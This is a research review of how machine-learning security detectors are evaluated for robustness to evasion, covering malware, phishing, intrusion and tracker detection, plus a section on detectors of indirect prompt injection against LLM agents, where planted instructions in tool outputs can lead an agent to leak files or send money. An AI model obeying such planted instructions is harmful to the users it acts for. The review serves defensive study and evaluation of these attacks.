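The strict criteria inflate some of the percentages. For example, Dietz and colleagues failed papers whose detectors used more than about seven features, a limit based on a well-known estimate of how many items people can hold in mind, and 63% of the papers failed. The PyPI detector, which uses about 380 features, would fail too, though an analyst could still learn which few of them had caused an alert. Dietz and colleagues also call their 1% limit for false positives arbitrary, and cite a user study in which some practitioners did not consider false alarms a major issue. The findings about missing information are harder to dispute, because readers can check whether a paper gives a false positive rate.

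Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023), in *SoK*, conclude that existing research hardly allows anyone to estimate the value of machine learning for detecting network intrusions. They object that many papers mainly aim to outperform earlier methods and overlook practical factors such as hardware. They then retested existing methods in hundreds of configurations, on four hardware platforms and in several adversarial scenarios, and checked their claims in a user study with security practitioners. An adversary is here one of the ordinary conditions under which a detector has to work, along with the speed of the computer. (Apruzzese also led the audit of 88 papers, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.)

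Papers that do include an adversary can still mislead, as Vitorino and colleagues show with an attack that ties up a web server by holding connections open. Suppose that the detector sees the shortest and the longest gap between packets, that these are 20 and 30 seconds in the original attack, and that the server closes any connection after 30 seconds of silence. An attacker in the feature space might change the two numbers in any of these ways:

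- To 22 and 28 seconds. The traffic is possible and still holds the connection open.
- To 18 and 32 seconds. The traffic is possible but harmless, because the server hangs up before the late packet arrives.
- To 26 and 24 seconds. No such traffic can exist, since the shortest gap would be longer than the longest.

All three might fool the model, so a test based only on the model's output would count three evasions, even though a real attacker could use only one of them. According to Vitorino and colleagues, various studies feed such altered numbers straight into a model without checking whether a network could produce them.

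### Malware and tabular data

Almost all the malware research papers that He and colleagues survey consider an adversary, but often one that is weaker or more narrowly defined than a real one could be. They divide the life of a detector into four stages: collecting files, extracting features, training the model and running it. They assign each attack to the first stage it affects, so poisoning counts as an attack on file collection even though its effects appear much later. They argue that earlier surveys concentrated on evasion of detectors already in use. Across all four stages, most attacks aim to get malware past the detector, and few researchers study the theft of models or training data.

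Several of their findings suggest that published robustness figures are too favourable. Attackers who query a detector and adjust their files have so far only added harmless-looking features, leaving the malicious ones unchanged. An attacker who also disguised the malicious features might evade detection more easily. Many current defences assume that the functions a program calls are hard to disguise, but recent adaptive attacks have broken that assumption. Certified defences, which guarantee that certain attacks cannot succeed, are still exploratory for malware. However, many of the attacks in the literature, especially backdoors, are impractical because they assume the attacker knows a great deal.

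He and colleagues also list 16 representative detectors and how their designers selected the training files. They record no specific selection method for 12 of them and random selection for three. Only the designers of MalwareExpert took account of time. A percentage based on 16 hand-picked systems would be unreliable, but the list gives little sign that designers of well-known detectors considered drift when they assembled their data.

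In two small experiments, the team looked for links between problems that researchers usually study separately. Poisoned malware detectors were not necessarily easier to evade than clean ones, although poisoned image classifiers are. The team suggests that this may be because real programs can be changed only in limited ways. They also found that tools for detecting concept drift recognised a high share of malware modified for evasion, probably because the modifications make a file unlike the training data. If this holds, an operator could get some robustness from a tool installed for adaptability, at least until attackers account for the drift detector.

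Whether leaving out an attack is a defect depends on the task. Vitorino and colleagues think outsiders can seldom poison network intrusion detectors, because developers usually train them on verified traffic in secure environments. Leaving out poisoning is more serious in malware research, where many of the files come from public repositories.

Dyrmishi and colleagues go further on what makes an attack realistic. An attacker who alters a row in a table must leave fixed features such as date of birth unchanged, keep each value within its type and range, and keep related features consistent. For example, total debt must still equal the mortgage plus the credit-card debt. Limiting the size of a change works reasonably well for images but does not ensure any of this. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one feature, but it makes the applicant a greater risk, so a bank that then refuses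 the loan has not been fooled.

Their seventh consideration, defence awareness, concerns whether researchers tried the attack on defended models, ideally with an adaptive attack. Arp and colleagues ask the reverse question about detectors, whether researchers tested them against attacks. Researchers could publish many papers on attacks against undefended models and many on detectors that nobody attacked, and still know little about how the attacks and detectors would fare against each other. The 53 papers come from medicine and finance as well as security, so figures for the whole group would not describe security detectors in particular.

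### Web trackers and cyber defence as a whole

Web trackers are scripts and other techniques that companies use to observe people as they move around the web. Browser extensions block trackers with lists that volunteers largely maintain by hand, and researchers have proposed detectors to compile or replace those lists. The adversary is usually a business rather than a criminal, but it has the same reason to avoid detection. Rieder and colleagues distinguish evasion, in which the detector examines the tracking and classifies it as benign, from circumvention, in which the tracking never passes through the detector. A robustness test that only modifies the detector's inputs would miss circumvention.

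Rieder and colleagues found that both simple and complex detectors had scored in the 80s or 90s for years, and they ask where the field should go if detection is "seemingly not a problem anymore". The scores alone do not justify that confidence. The same paper says that trackers regularly adapt to evade detection, and researchers would also see years of high scores on fixed data if they had mostly not tested for evasion.

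The review was otherwise careful. Two people independently screened each of the 832 papers, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was 0.801 on Krippendorff's alpha, just above the usual threshold for reliability, and 0.943 on a measure that corrects for the large number of excluded papers. These figures show that the two people applied the screening rules consistently, but not that the rules suited a question the reviewers weren't asking.

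Chizari and colleagues recorded 312 attack labels and 96 datasets in the 99 studies they reviewed. In this review, an "attack" is what the detector is supposed to catch, such as a flood of traffic that takes a server down, not an attempt to fool the detector. Researchers concentrated on attacks that are easy to see from outside and paid much less attention to what intruders do once they are in. They also repeatedly used three public datasets, CIC-IDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and NSL-KDD. Dietz and colleagues found that the same three were the most used in their own sample, with CIC-IDS2017 in almost a quarter of the papers. The two samples probably overlap, so the findings are not fully independent, but their agreement makes dataset concentration one of the better supported results in these reviews. As in the Kitsune experiment, a high score may therefore reflect the peculiarities of one recording.

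### No count covers all three properties

No reviewers appear to have coded the same papers for robustness, adaptability and explainability. Dietz and colleagues come closest, with three hypotheses on explainability, one on generalisation and none specifically on evasion. Reviews of explainable security models use different samples. In one of them, *SoK* (2022), 25.9% of the studies used models that people can interpret directly.

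This leaves open whether the same researchers neglect all three or different groups each neglect one. Percentages from a single sample can give a minimum for the overlap. If 64% of Dietz and colleagues' papers may not generalise and 78% leave decisions unclear, then at least 42% have both problems, because 64 + 78 − 100 = 42. This calculation doesn't work across different reviews, because two-thirds of one sample and three quarters of another might have no papers in common, and the reviews used different definitions.

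### Detectors of prompt injection

Test results for prompt-injection detectors, a recent example, depend largely on the choice of test data. An LLM agent is a language model that reads emails, web pages or records through software tools and acts on a user's behalf. Anyone who can write text the agent will read can hide instructions in it, which is called indirect prompt injection. A detector screens the output of each tool and removes what looks like an injection. The agent may forward a private file or send money if the detector misses an injection, and may be unable to finish the task if the detector flags a harmless output.

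Teams tend to choose these detectors by their scores on public benchmarks. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. The study covers fifteen detectors released between 2023 and 2026, including two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, plus two general language models prompted to act as judges. It uses three benchmarks. BIPIA, which is widely used, hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work, for example in a bank or an airline's customer service.

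Both agent benchmarks come with the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and saved the outputs, which were benign because the data contained no injections. Liu then added injections to the data, reran the calls, and counted an output as injected if it had changed. τ-bench has no attacks of its own, so Liu put injections into product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write.

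The table gives results for six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. For the other three columns, Liu set the threshold on each benchmark so that the detector flagged 1% of the benign texts.

| Detector | Benign AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | BIPIA injections caught | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught |
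|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 even between the two agent benchmarks. False alarms were more consistent between the agent benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.67, but false alarms on ordinary prose did not predict those on agent benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of benign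 τ-bench outputs. PIGuard classified a message confirming a changed password as an attack with complete confidence.

PIGuard's published training data help explain its score. They contain 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half and 31% of its clean emails. None of the test-half attacks appear, so PIGuard's developers did nothing unusual. But the attacks in both halves came from the same generator and are embedded in the same kinds of text, and PIGuard's detection rate fell only from 97.9% to 95.1% when Liu left out the training-half attacks. Liu searched only for exact copies, so the true overlap may be larger.

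PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench tool outputs, but only as short prompts. This did not help PIGuard detect them in the new surrounding text. It caught 52.1% of the outputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with an unfamiliar one. Horizon-Labs led both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmark attacks in the five of its training datasets that contain agent or document injections. Its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs, the form that the agent benchmarks use. On this evidence, a detector's training inputs need to resemble the texts it will screen, and including the same attacks matters less.

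Adjusting the inputs helped only partly. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs but kept the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks. But with the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 3.0% of attacks. The two judges, which also saw the user's request, caught between 54% and 78% of the injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best detectors did. Nearly every method except PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, missed most of the BIPIA injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task.

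Only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public training data to audit, so the explanation rests mainly on these two detectors. The agents were simulated, and Liu expects the exact rates to differ in real use. Liu, the sole author, used an AI assistant to write and run the experiments and draft the paper, but has published the code, so others can check the figures. The study has an explicit threat model, in which the attacker can write some of the text that a tool returns but cannot change the agent or the detector. But the attacks came from public benchmarks, and nobody rewrote them after seeing what a detector caught. Liu therefore treats all the detection rates, including the 100% for Horizon-Labs, as upper bounds on the detectors' performance against an attacker who adapts to them.

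## How is robustness to evasion measured, and how far do scores fall?

To test robustness to evasion, researchers take malicious inputs, change them within stated limits to get past a detector, and count how many it still catches. In recent experiments, detectors lost between a few per cent and all of their score, and much of the difference comes from how hard the researchers tried to evade them.

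### Evasion as a search for a low score

In the notation introduced earlier, z is a malicious object, φ extracts its features, s is the model's score and t is the threshold. The attacker's problem is to

minimise s(φ(T(z))) over all transformations T that the threat model permits,

and she succeeds as soon as the score is below t. Montaruli uses an objective of this form for phishing pages, with T as a sequence of edits to the page's code. Researchers can also turn the problem round and look for the smallest or cheapest change that brings the score below t.

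Few security detectors are differentiable, so researchers usually search for evasions by trial and error. They try a change and keep it if it lowers the detector's score.

A search like this may miss the lowest possible score, so a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the lowest score that any permitted version of a file could get is 0.2. A weak search might stop at 0.6, and the researchers would count the detector as robust for this file although an evasive version exists. A better search that reaches 0.4 would prove the weakness, because it produces an evasive file that anyone can inspect.

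### Why a small numerical distance is not enough

Image research usually permits only changes that keep the altered picture x′ within a small distance ε of the original x, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε for some measure of distance. Pierazzi and colleagues, comparing attacks from different fields, show that this limit both stops a picture of one thing from turning into a picture of another and keeps the alteration too faint for people to notice.

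For programs, web pages and network traffic, limiting the size of a change does not ensure that the altered input still works as before. Changing one byte can stop a program from running, while a long addition may not affect what it does. Security researchers therefore need four problem-space constraints: available transformations, preserved semantics, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing.

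Plausibility is the hardest of these to check automatically, and some teams have asked developers or other experts to judge it. Pierazzi and colleagues checked earlier attacks on Android malware detectors against the four constraints and found that some fell short. One team had only added entries that a defender could recognise as unused and remove. Another may have changed what its apps did, which could explain why many of them failed after modification.

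Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an evasive object can exist only if an evasive list of feature values exists within the limits that real objects impose. Such a list doesn't guarantee that the object exists unless the attacker can set every feature to any value, as is roughly the case with pixels. So the detector is safe from the permitted changes if a complete search of the feature space finds no evasive values. If the search does find some, someone still has to build an object with those values to show that evasion is possible.

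They then built such objects from a collection of about 170,000 Android apps, roughly a tenth of them malware. They assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector. They split the apps into training and test sets at random, not by date, so that they wouldn't mistake concept drift for a successful attack. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the Drebin detector flagged 5,330, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM flagged 4,108. The team then tried to disguise each flagged app without changing its malicious code. Every app that their tools processed without an error evaded the detector that had flagged it, on average after a few minutes of computation. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features than evading Drebin.

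### Success rates and curves

The simplest measure of such a test is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = modified malicious inputs labelled benign / all modified malicious inputs.

The rate depends on which inputs the researchers count. Pierazzi and colleagues left out the 622 malicious apps that Drebin had already missed, since including them would have counted the detector's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attack. They also left out apps that made their tools crash. Their 100% rate therefore measures the detector's weakness well, but it overstates the share of malware that an attacker with the same tools could disguise.

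A single detection rate also doesn't show how much work the attacker had to do. A security evaluation curve plots the detection rate against the strength of the attack, which can be the number of changes, the number of queries or another measure of effort. The false positive rate stays fixed along the curve, because otherwise a designer could make any detector look robust by lowering its threshold and accepting more false alarms. Two detectors that start with the same detection rate may have very different curves, and an operator would want the one whose rate stays high until the attack takes a lot of effort.

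### Weak and strong attacks on the same phishing detectors

Montaruli's thesis contains such curves for six detectors of phishing pages, which combine three models (logistic regression, a random forest and a convolutional neural network, or CNN) with two sets of features. One set describes only the page's HTML, and the other adds features of the web address. The dataset had 5,511 benign and 1,012 phishing pages, and the attacks started from 100 phishing pages in the test set. The attacker edited real HTML in ways designed to preserve how the page looked and worked, and could submit each page to the detector up to 36 times and read its score.

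For comparison, Montaruli also ran two simpler attacks from SpacePhish, an earlier benchmark led by Apruzzese. The attacker makes one kind of addition to the page and never queries the detector. In one attack she knows nothing about the detector, and in the other she knows how one of its features works. The table shows the share of the 100 pages that each detector caught at an FPR of 1%.

| Detector | Unmodified pages | Simple attack, no knowledge | Simple attack, one known feature | Optimised attack |
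|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, HTML features | 81% | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| CNN, HTML and address | 94% | 93% | 90% | 0% |
| Random forest, HTML features | 95% | 90% | 79% | 0% |
| Random forest, HTML and address | 97% | 96% | 90% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, HTML features | 72% | 51% | 53% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, HTML and address | 86% | 77% | 72% | 0% |

The random forest with both feature sets still caught at least 90% of the pages under the simple attacks, so testing only those would have made it look very robust. The optimised attack cut its detection rate to zero within about 30 queries. It held out slightly longer than the other five detectors, still catching 53% of the pages after 11 queries, when the others were all below 50%. Adding features of the web address didn't protect any of the detectors in the end, even though the attacker never changed an address.

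With only 100 pages, a result of zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%, which is still very low. How far the result extends to other detectors is less clear. The thesis calls the attack black-box because the attacker doesn't know exactly which features a detector uses. But Montaruli had studied the features that researchers commonly publish, including those of these six detectors, and designed edits against each of them. A commercial detector with unpublished features or hidden scores might be harder to evade. Montaruli leaves tests on commercial detectors to future work.

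### Putting a price on each change

Besides querying the detector, an attacker has to alter the phishing site, and *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost to each alteration. It uses a public dataset of 11,055 websites, each described by 30 features that can be suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker may only move features towards legitimate. A change that a phisher could make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes weeks, such as building up visitor traffic, costs four. Most phishing campaigns are over within three days, so the high-cost changes are largely out of reach.

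For each phishing site that a detector caught, the team computed the minimal evasion cost (MEC), the lowest total price of changes that make the detector label the site legitimate. Because each feature has only three values, they could search the combinations in order of price and get the exact answer, up to a budget of 18 units. This removes the usual doubt about whether a better attacker would have found something cheaper, at least among the changes they allowed. They then plotted the evasion survival rate,

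S(B) = the share of caught sites whose MEC is greater than B,

which is a security evaluation curve with the attacker's budget B as the measure of strength.

The four models tested had accuracies between 92.7% and 96.5% on unmodified sites. On 300 phishing sites that all four detected, the median MEC was 2 units for every model. With a budget of 4 units, almost every site evaded detection. Three low-cost features accounted for more than 80% of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions. A simpler search limited to 50 queries did only slightly worse, and the share of sites still detected at a budget of 2 units was at most eight percentage points higher.

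Allagan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on how easily attackers can change the features, not on how complex the model is. They support this with a theorem: if an attacker can evade a detector on a share α of the caught sites with one change of the easiest kind, then at least a share α of those sites have an MEC no greater than the cost of that change. The theorem is true but proves less than they suggest, because α depends on the model. A model that gave little weight to easily changed features could have a smaller α. With all 30 features, α was only about 0.31, which is less than half, so the theorem doesn't explain why the median MEC was 2 for all four models.

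Their experiments with fewer features are better evidence. In one, they kept eight features, most of them slow to change, and assumed that nobody could make the slowest ones look fully legitimate in time. The attacker then failed on 17% to 19% of sites against the three models built from decision trees, though accuracy on unmodified sites also fell, to about 90%. The attacker still succeeded every time against logistic regression.

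The team worked only in the feature space, changing values in a table without building web pages, so some of the cheap evasions may not be possible in practice. The dataset is old, from 2015, and the prices are assumptions. When the team doubled the price of the cheap changes, the median MEC also doubled, but the same three features remained the weak points.

### Do scores on unmodified data predict robustness?

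In both phishing experiments, the most accurate detectors were about as easy to evade as the least accurate. Results for text messages and network traffic vary more, so they are more useful for comparing scores on clean data with scores under attack.

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors of phishing by text message on English and Swahili messages. Two, a random forest and XGBoost, rely on how often particular words and word sequences occur. A third, CNN+BiLSTM, is a neural network that reads whole words in order. The last two, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Both were trained on many languages and split words into smaller pieces.

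The team used a language model to rewrite the messages at three levels of intensity, by disguising characters, disrupting the spacing or swapping words between languages. These are changes to the real object, the text that a recipient would see, and the team read a sample to check that it was still legible. They measured the relative loss in F1, the score that combines precision and recall:

relative loss = (F1 on clean text − F1 under attack) / F1 on clean text.

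The table gives each model's worst result.

| Model | F1 on clean text | Lowest F1 under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.941 | 0.044 | 95% |
| XGBoost | 0.895 | 0.011 | 99% |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 0.897 | 0.250 | 72% |
| mBERT | 0.943 | 0.639 | 32% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.957 | 0.621 | 35% |

The random forest and mBERT scored almost the same on clean text, but under attack the random forest became useless while mBERT kept two-thirds of its score. Clean scores gave some indication of robustness, since the two models with the highest clean scores were also the most robust. Chiuseni and colleagues attach some importance to XLM-RoBERTa beating mBERT on clean text and then losing more under attack. But the test set had only about 71 malicious messages, so one or two could account for the difference on clean text.

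The two groups of models faced different attacks. Untargeted rewriting lowered the transformers' scores by less than 3%, so the team targeted the words these models gave the most attention. The transformers did better even against this tailored attack, so their advantage over the other three models is probably real. However, unlike in the phishing-page experiment, the team did not keep rewriting messages in response to a model's scores, so a determined attacker might push the transformers well below 0.62.

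Attack intensity affected scores as much as the choice of model did. With disguised characters, the random forest lost 6% of its score at low intensity, 54% at medium and 95% at high. No model lost more than 6% at low intensity under any of the three methods, so testing only at that level would have made all five look robust.

Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, compared fifteen network intrusion detection models under eight attack methods. In these transfer attacks, Alatawi computed changes that would fool one neural network, then gave the same altered records to the other fourteen models. This represents an attacker who cannot examine the real detector and hopes it shares the weaknesses of a substitute. Alatawi altered only feature values, and acknowledges that the test does not show whether real traffic could produce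 them.

Average recall on attack traffic fell from 87% to 67%. That understates the damage, because the second figure comes from a mixture of 205,224 altered records and 230,879 attack records that nobody had altered. If the models still caught 87% of the unaltered records, their recall r on the altered ones follows from

0.67 × 436,103 = 0.87 × 230,879 + r × 205,224,

which gives r ≈ 0.45. The attack success rate was therefore about 55%. This agrees with the 0.56 in the paper's detailed results but not with the 0.41 in its abstract.

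Five models tied for the best balanced accuracy (the average of recall on attacks and recall on normal traffic) on clean data, at 0.98. Their scores fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the test set included altered records. LightGBM, another model built from decision trees, started slightly lower at 0.96 but fell only to 0.91. By the same calculation as above, the random forest detected about 29% of the altered records and LightGBM about 75%, although their recall on clean attack records was almost the same (97% and 98%).

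A small drop doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. The naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier, lost only six points of recall, but it had caught just 54% of attacks to begin with. In Alatawi's results, the weakest models on clean data stayed weak under attack, but clean scores didn't help in choosing among the good models, which is the choice an operator faces.

### How adaptive attacks broke published defences

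Alatawi's average also hides how much the eight methods differed. The three most effective had median success rates of 82% to 88%, and an attacker would presumably use one of those. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye and colleagues, recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each input. If one attack gets half of the files past a detector and a second attack gets the other half past, each has a success rate of 50%. Counting the better attack for each file gives 100%, which is what an attacker with both methods would achieve.

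The same paper requires an adaptive attack to start only after the designers have completely specified their defence. If the designers then repair a weakness, they need a new attack that takes the repair into account. The paper compares the final attack to a final check on test data, which designers must not use to tune the model.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses earlier reviews to trace how testing against adaptive attacks became common. Almost none of the defences that Carlini and Wagner reviewed in 2017 had been tested this way. In Athalye and colleagues' 2018 review, a third had, and by 2020 nearly all new defences came with such a test.

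Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences, selected to cover a variety of ideas. Although almost all the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, every defence was substantially less accurate under the team's attacks than its designers had claimed. Most added no robustness. The designers of twelve accepted that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

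The team needed no new techniques, and its attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had used. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence and had not adapted it to their own. Some of their attacks optimised a poor stand-in for evasion, so even a perfect search could fail to find an evasive input. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to make the network's output jump when the input changes slightly. This deprives attackers of useful gradients but does not remove the inputs that fool the network, and some search methods work without gradients.

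No single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing cannot be automated. The defences were for neural networks facing small numerical changes, so their failure rate may not hold for malware or phishing detectors. Those detectors probably also need to be tested with attacks tailored to them. Montaruli's random forest, for example, caught 96% of pages under an attack borrowed from earlier work and none under an attack designed for detectors of its kind.

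### What a credible test requires

A fully adversary-aware study already needs a threat model, real objects and an adaptive attack. The history and the experiments suggest some further requirements:

- The researchers fix the false positive rate before the attack, as well as the changes, queries and costs they allow.
- They attack the finished detector as a whole, from feature extraction to threshold, and design a new attack after every change to it.
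- They use several methods and count an input as lost if any of them succeeds.
- They raise the attack's strength until detection collapses or the attacker reaches the limits of the threat model, and they publish the whole curve.
- They report failed attempts and excluded inputs, and release their code so that others can try a better attack.

None of the four recent experiments fully meets this standard. Montaruli's comes closest, with real pages, a fixed false positive rate and an attacker who responds to the detector's scores. Allagan and colleagues searched exhaustively, but only among feature values. Chiuseni and colleagues changed real messages, but without feedback from the detector. Alatawi used many methods, but tested them on a substitute for the detector. Most of these shortcomings make the detectors look more robust, so the true losses are probably at least as large as the published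 ones when attackers can do what the researchers assumed. The feature-space results are an exception, because some of the successful evasions may be impossible to build.

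## What do detectors designed for an adversary do differently, and what does it cost?

A designer who expects evasion can limit how far any single change lowers a file's score, stop some kinds of change from lowering it at all, or train the detector on disguised malware. Researchers have tried all three on real malware, and each works reasonably well against the attacker its designers had in mind. The resulting detectors usually catch less ordinary malware, and some also need much more computing time.

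### Spreading weight over many features

Drebin, the Android detector, works by addition. It records which of several thousand features an app has, such as permissions and web addresses. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the feature suggests malware and negative if it suggests a benign app. The score is

f(x) = w · x + b,

where x is a list of zeros and ones, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Drebin flags the app if f(x) ≥ 0. An attacker who knows the weights will start with the features that have the largest ones.

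Suppose a malicious file scores 3.5 above the detector's threshold. If one permitted change can subtract 4 from the score, that change alone is enough to evade the detector. If no change can subtract more than 1, evasion takes at least four changes, because three would leave the file at least 0.5 above the threshold. In general, if a file scores m above the threshold and no change can subtract more than c, the attacker needs more than m / c changes.

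Dividing every weight by four would achieve nothing, because m would shrink along with c. The evidence has to come from many features with modest weights. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis and colleagues forced this on Drebin by setting an upper and a lower limit on every weight. Drebin's training method already penalises any training app that is less than 1 on the correct side of the threshold, so the model could not simply scale everything down. They chose the limits by maximising

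A + λS,

where A is the detection rate on unmodified apps at an FPR of 1%, and S is the average detection rate under simulated attacks of growing strength. They set λ to only 0.01, so that robustness would not cost much ordinary detection. The largest weight fell from about 2.5 to 0.5.

They then attacked both versions with full knowledge of the weights. Changing two features cut Drebin's detection rate to 60%, while the hardened version took 15 changes to fall that far. On unmodified apps, the hardened version caught only slightly less malware at the same false positive rate. A stricter version used only features from the app's manifest (the file that declares its permissions and components), which attackers can hardly remove, but it did significantly worse on ordinary malware.

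An attacker who made enough changes could give a malicious app almost the same features as benign apps, and no learning algorithm could then separate them. Demontis and colleagues argued that so many changes would be hard to make without breaking the app. Later work undermines this argument. Pierazzi and colleagues' automated tools evaded the hardened detector with every app they could process. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) retested the detector on newer apps, against an attacker who could add up to 100 fragments of benign code, each of which could change several features. An attacker who knew the model evaded it every time. An attacker who knew nothing about it and added fragments at random still got 68.5% of the detected malware through, compared with 66.8% for ordinary Drebin. Spreading the weights makes an attacker do more work, but automated tools can do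 most of it.

### Detectors whose score can only rise

Malware authors can usually add code or data to a program more safely than they can remove it. A monotone detector takes advantage of this, because adding content can never lower its score. If S is the set of features in a file and o is whatever the attacker adds, then

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S).

A file that was above the threshold therefore stays above it, however much the attacker adds and however much she knows about the detector.

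An ordinary detector might give an app 3 points for sending text messages and 2 for containing a suspicious web address, subtract 1 for each popular advertising library, and flag any app that scores 4 or more. A malicious app with the first two features scores 5, but adding two libraries lowers its score to 3, so it passes. A monotone detector can't subtract points for the libraries, so the app would still score 5. But if the attacker encrypts the address so that the feature extractor no longer finds it, the score falls to 3 and the app gets past the monotone detector too.

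Monotone detectors thus defeat additions but not removals. Demontis and colleagues explain that removals are harder because, for instance, an app needs its permissions, and encrypting a string means adding code to decrypt it, which may look suspicious. A careless edit can also make Android close the app. Removals are still possible, but Herzog and colleagues leave them out of their threat model.

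With monotone scoring, benign features can't lower an app's score. A benign app that contains every feature of a malicious one must therefore score at least as high. An earlier monotone detector for Windows programs, by Incer and colleagues, had a detection rate about 13% lower as a result.

Herzog and colleagues tried to reduce this cost with an Android detector called MalSets. It works in three steps:

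- A text encoder and a small neural network turn each text string extracted from the app into 200 numbers, none of them negative.
- For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value that any string in the app produced.
- It multiplies these 200 values by weights that cannot be negative and adds the results to get the score.

A new string can raise one of the maximum values but can't lower any. The encoder also lets the detector use strings that did not occur in its training data, which is useful because the usual fixed list of 10,000 features covers only about a quarter of the strings in a typical app.

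The team used 224,965 apps from Google Play, about a tenth of them malware. They trained MalSets and other detectors on apps from 2021, then updated them every month with labels for 400 new apps, generally the ones a detector was least certain about. They report results for the 30 months from July 2022 in three settings. In the first, nobody attacks. In the second, an attacker modifies the malware each month, but the modified apps never enter the training data. In the third, the modified apps can enter the training data, as they might in real use. The attacker in this third setting either stops modifying an app as soon as it passes the detector (3A) or continues until the detector is also confident enough not to select it for labelling (3B).

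Five attacks added code fragments from benign apps, with methods ranging from random choice to a white-box search for the most effective fragment. The table shows the white-box results as F1 percentages.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Detected malware that evades, setting 2 | F1, setting 3A | F1, setting 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drebin with limited weights | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 | 3.4 |
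| DRMD, the most accurate earlier detector | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| Monotone decision trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| MalSets without the limit on final weights | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 | 38.4 |

No attack got any detected malware past MalSets. That follows from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly confirms that the program works as designed. The team calculated how each fragment would change the features and did not build every modified app. Without an attack, making MalSets monotone lowers its F1 by 9.7 points, or 20%. Drebin loses 23% when it is made monotone in the same study, a similar relative loss. Monotone MalSets still scores far higher than monotone Drebin, mostly because its unrestricted version starts higher.

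MalSets' advantage under attack depends on whether analysts see the modified malware. In setting 2 they don't, and the unrestricted version's F1 falls to 2.3. In setting 3A they label some of it, and retraining brings the unrestricted version within two points of MalSets. An operator who rarely faces this kind of attack would do better with the unrestricted version. F1 combines missed malware with false alarms, so the 9.7 points do not measure the extra work for analysts.

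Monotone scoring does not prevent poisoning either. Herzog and colleagues note that an attacker might add malicious features to benign apps in the training data.

### Training on disguised malware

Adversarial training adds modified malware, correctly labelled, to a detector's training data. Decision trees have no gradients for computing the modifications, so Montaruli and colleagues had to rewrite real Python packages to train their PyPI detector.

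The team used six kinds of rewriting. Some change how addresses and commands are written in the code, and others rename parts of the program, insert code that has no effect, or express the same function call differently. All are meant to preserve what the package does, which the team checked with automated tests and on some real malicious packages. A search program combined the changes and used the detector's score to look for the most evasive version.

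The team reports that these rewritings succeeded against existing detectors 87.42% of the time overall. The table shows the share of malicious packages that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Unmodified packages | Rewritten packages |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog (fixed rules, no machine learning) | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% |
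| XGBoost | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| XGBoost with adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

GuardDog shows why a success rate needs a baseline, since it missed most of the packages before anyone rewrote them. XGBoost's features already included counts of common disguises, but it still lost about three quarters of its detections until it had disguised examples to learn from. Adversarial training then raised detection of rewritten packages from 24.3% to 86.8%, about 3.6 times as high. (The paper's figure of 2.5 times is the size of the increase relative to the starting value.)

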